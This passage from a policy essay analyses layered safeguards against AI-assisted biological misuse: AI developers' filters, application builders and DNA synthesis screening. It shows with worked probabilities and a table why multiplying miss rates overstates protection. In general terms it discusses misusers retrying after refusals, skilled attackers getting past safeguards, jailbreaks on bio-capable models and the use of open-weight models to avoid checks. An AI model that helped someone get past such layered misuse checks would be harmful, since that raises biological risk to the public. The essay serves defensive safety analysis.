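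Some operators, particularly application builders, probably do less to prevent misuse because other layers exist, but the size of the effect is unknown. Once the American DNA screening rules are in full force, a researcher with access to AI developers' records could look for the effect by comparing what developers spend on biological filters with what they spend on filters for other dangers.

### Why slackness could go unnoticed

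If an operator became less careful, it would probably see no sign of the change, especially if a later layer blocked the extra misuse attempts that got through without alerting anyone upstream. The operator's weakened filter could then become a latent condition.

Developers' attacks on their own safeguards may not reveal it either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that finding no problem in such a test doesn't mean the risk is low, especially if the testers had little time or access. It also says outside assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks have so far been limited.

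Testing one layer alone can also give the wrong impression of the whole system. Yang added more rules to the fixed-rule check, which reduced its miss rate by a fifth when tested alone. But combined with any three of the AI judges, the expanded rules caught nothing that the original rules and the same judges would have missed.

Finding such problems requires testing several layers together, as undercover testers do when they try to get weapons through whole airport checkpoints. The MIT test covered only gene synthesis companies, and NIST's planned tests will cover only DNA screening. With the operators' permission, testers could send a fictional customer with a harmless stand-in project through the checks of an AI developer, an application builder and a gene synthesis company. Repeated tests could measure how often the customer gets past all three, which people now estimate by multiplying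 the layers' separate failure rates.

The argument depends on slackness going unnoticed. If a company keeps measuring its safeguards' miss rates under normal conditions, the latest figures will reflect any loss of effort, and so will their product. But if the misses are correlated, the product will be wrong even when every figure is current.

Operators also publish few numbers that anyone could multiply together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike rules in aviation or nuclear power. People who overestimate the protection may therefore be relying more often on an impression that several layers must be very safe than on a written calculation.

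### Misusers choose their route

When a nurse rejects a wrong dose, nobody tries to get it past the check another way, but someone trying to misuse an AI can try again after a refusal. Suppose a layer misses 10% of attempts, and someone can make ten independent attempts at no risk. The chance that at least one gets through is 65%. If the person can do the same at each of three layers, the chance of getting past all three is about 28%, far above the 0.1% chance with one attempt at each. Banning accounts and reporting refused orders help keep this figure down by making repeated attempts harder and riskier.

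Misusers also differ in skill. Suppose one in ten is skilled enough to get past any given layer 55% of the time, and the others get past it 5% of the time. Used alone, each layer would miss 10% of misusers. But the skilled ones make up more than half of those who get past the first layer and about 93% of those who get past two. About 1.7% of all misusers get past all three.

The best-informed misusers will avoid some layers, for example by downloading an open-weight model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which also criticises the Swiss cheese model, argues for putting safeguards where they matter most in the system or, better still, removing the hazard by design. By that reasoning, a check that every route must pass through is worth more than a stricter filter at one AI developer. This is a reason to make DNA screening universal.

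*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also raises doubts about relying only on prevention. It says that people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biochemical abilities, and it makes preparing society for failures and misuse a separate research priority. Preparations such as detecting outbreaks early would help whichever route a misuser had taken.

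Some traits of misusers can make layers more effective. A person planning an attack may have little money or patience, may not know which suppliers are careless, and may give up after one refusal. Some misusers can therefore be deterred, unlike random errors. Nobody knows how many real misusers resemble the skilled tenth in the example.

### Three layers that each miss 10%

The table compares these problems for three layers, such as an AI developer, an application builder and a gene synthesis company. Each layer would miss 10% of attempts even when working at full effort. In the rows with a shared reason, 5% of attempts get past every layer for the same reason, perhaps because the misuser works in a real laboratory and has credentials that all three accept.

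| Assumption | Each layer's miss rate | Attempts that get past all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, full effort | 10% | 0.1% |
| Independent misses, reduced effort | 25% | 1.6% |
| One misuser in ten is skilled, full effort | 10% | 1.7% |
| Shared reason, full effort | 10% | about 5% |
| Shared reason, reduced effort | 25% | about 6% |
| One layer alone, full effort | 10% | 10% |

Multiplying the original miss rates understates the number of successful attempts by a factor of 16 when effort falls, and by a factor of about 50 when 5% of attempts get past every layer for the same reason. If both problems occur, the shared reason accounts for most of the successful attempts. Getting all three operators back to full effort would then reduce the success rate only from about 6% to 5%, so the money would be better spent on finding out what the layers have in common.

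Layers also cope less well with a growing number of attackers when they miss attempts for the same reason. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) uses simplified models to argue that a few more or better defences may hold off an exponential increase in independent attackers. If three layers each independently miss one attempt in ten, one attempt in 1,000 gets through all three. When attempts rise from 1,000 to 10,000, expected successes rise from one to ten, and a fourth layer with the same miss rate brings them back to one. But if 5% of attempts can get through every layer for the same reason, successes rise from about 50 to about 500, and a fourth layer with the same weakness hardly reduces them.

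Expert forecasts assume much less protection than multiplication would give. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biosecurity and biology experts estimated the yearly risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3% at baseline and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With that AI capability, it was 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

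These two measures would thus remove roughly nine-tenths of the added risk, about as much as one layer that misses 10%. Two independent layers that each miss 10% would leave only 1%. The comparison is rough, because DNA screening would also reduce risks that have nothing to do with AI, and the experts may have assumed weaker layers. The experts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

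None of the problems in the table makes three layers worse than one. Reduced effort alone would do so only if each layer missed more than about 46% of attempts, because three such layers would together miss about 10% (0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46), as many as one layer working alone. If 5% of attempts also share a way through, the threshold falls to about 41%. The three organisations in the volunteer's dilemma were just over that threshold, but only because each one often skipped the check.

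The laboratory results don't suggest a drop in effort that large. In the first Berlin experiment, having a partner nearly doubled the share of diagnoses that people left unchecked. If AI operators' miss rates rose in the same proportion, from 10% to about 19%, three layers with independent misses would let through about 0.6% of attempts.

A rise from 10% to 46% is more than fourfold. Among the cases, only the Gujarat audits show a difference that large, and those auditors had a financial reason, largely unrelated to other layers, to miss violations. An extra layer is therefore more likely to do harm if it lets operators profit from overlooking problems than if it only makes them slightly less attentive.

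A third layer becomes harmful more easily when the first two work well. Two independent layers that each miss 10% let through 1%. If adding a third made all three miss more than about 22%, more attempts would get through than before. At 25%, the total would be 1.6%. But the new layer would have to more than double every layer's miss rate, and in the shouting experiment, adding the first partner reduced effort far more than adding later ones did. So it is much easier to show that multiplying miss rates overstates the protection from layers than to show that adding a layer makes misuse more likely.
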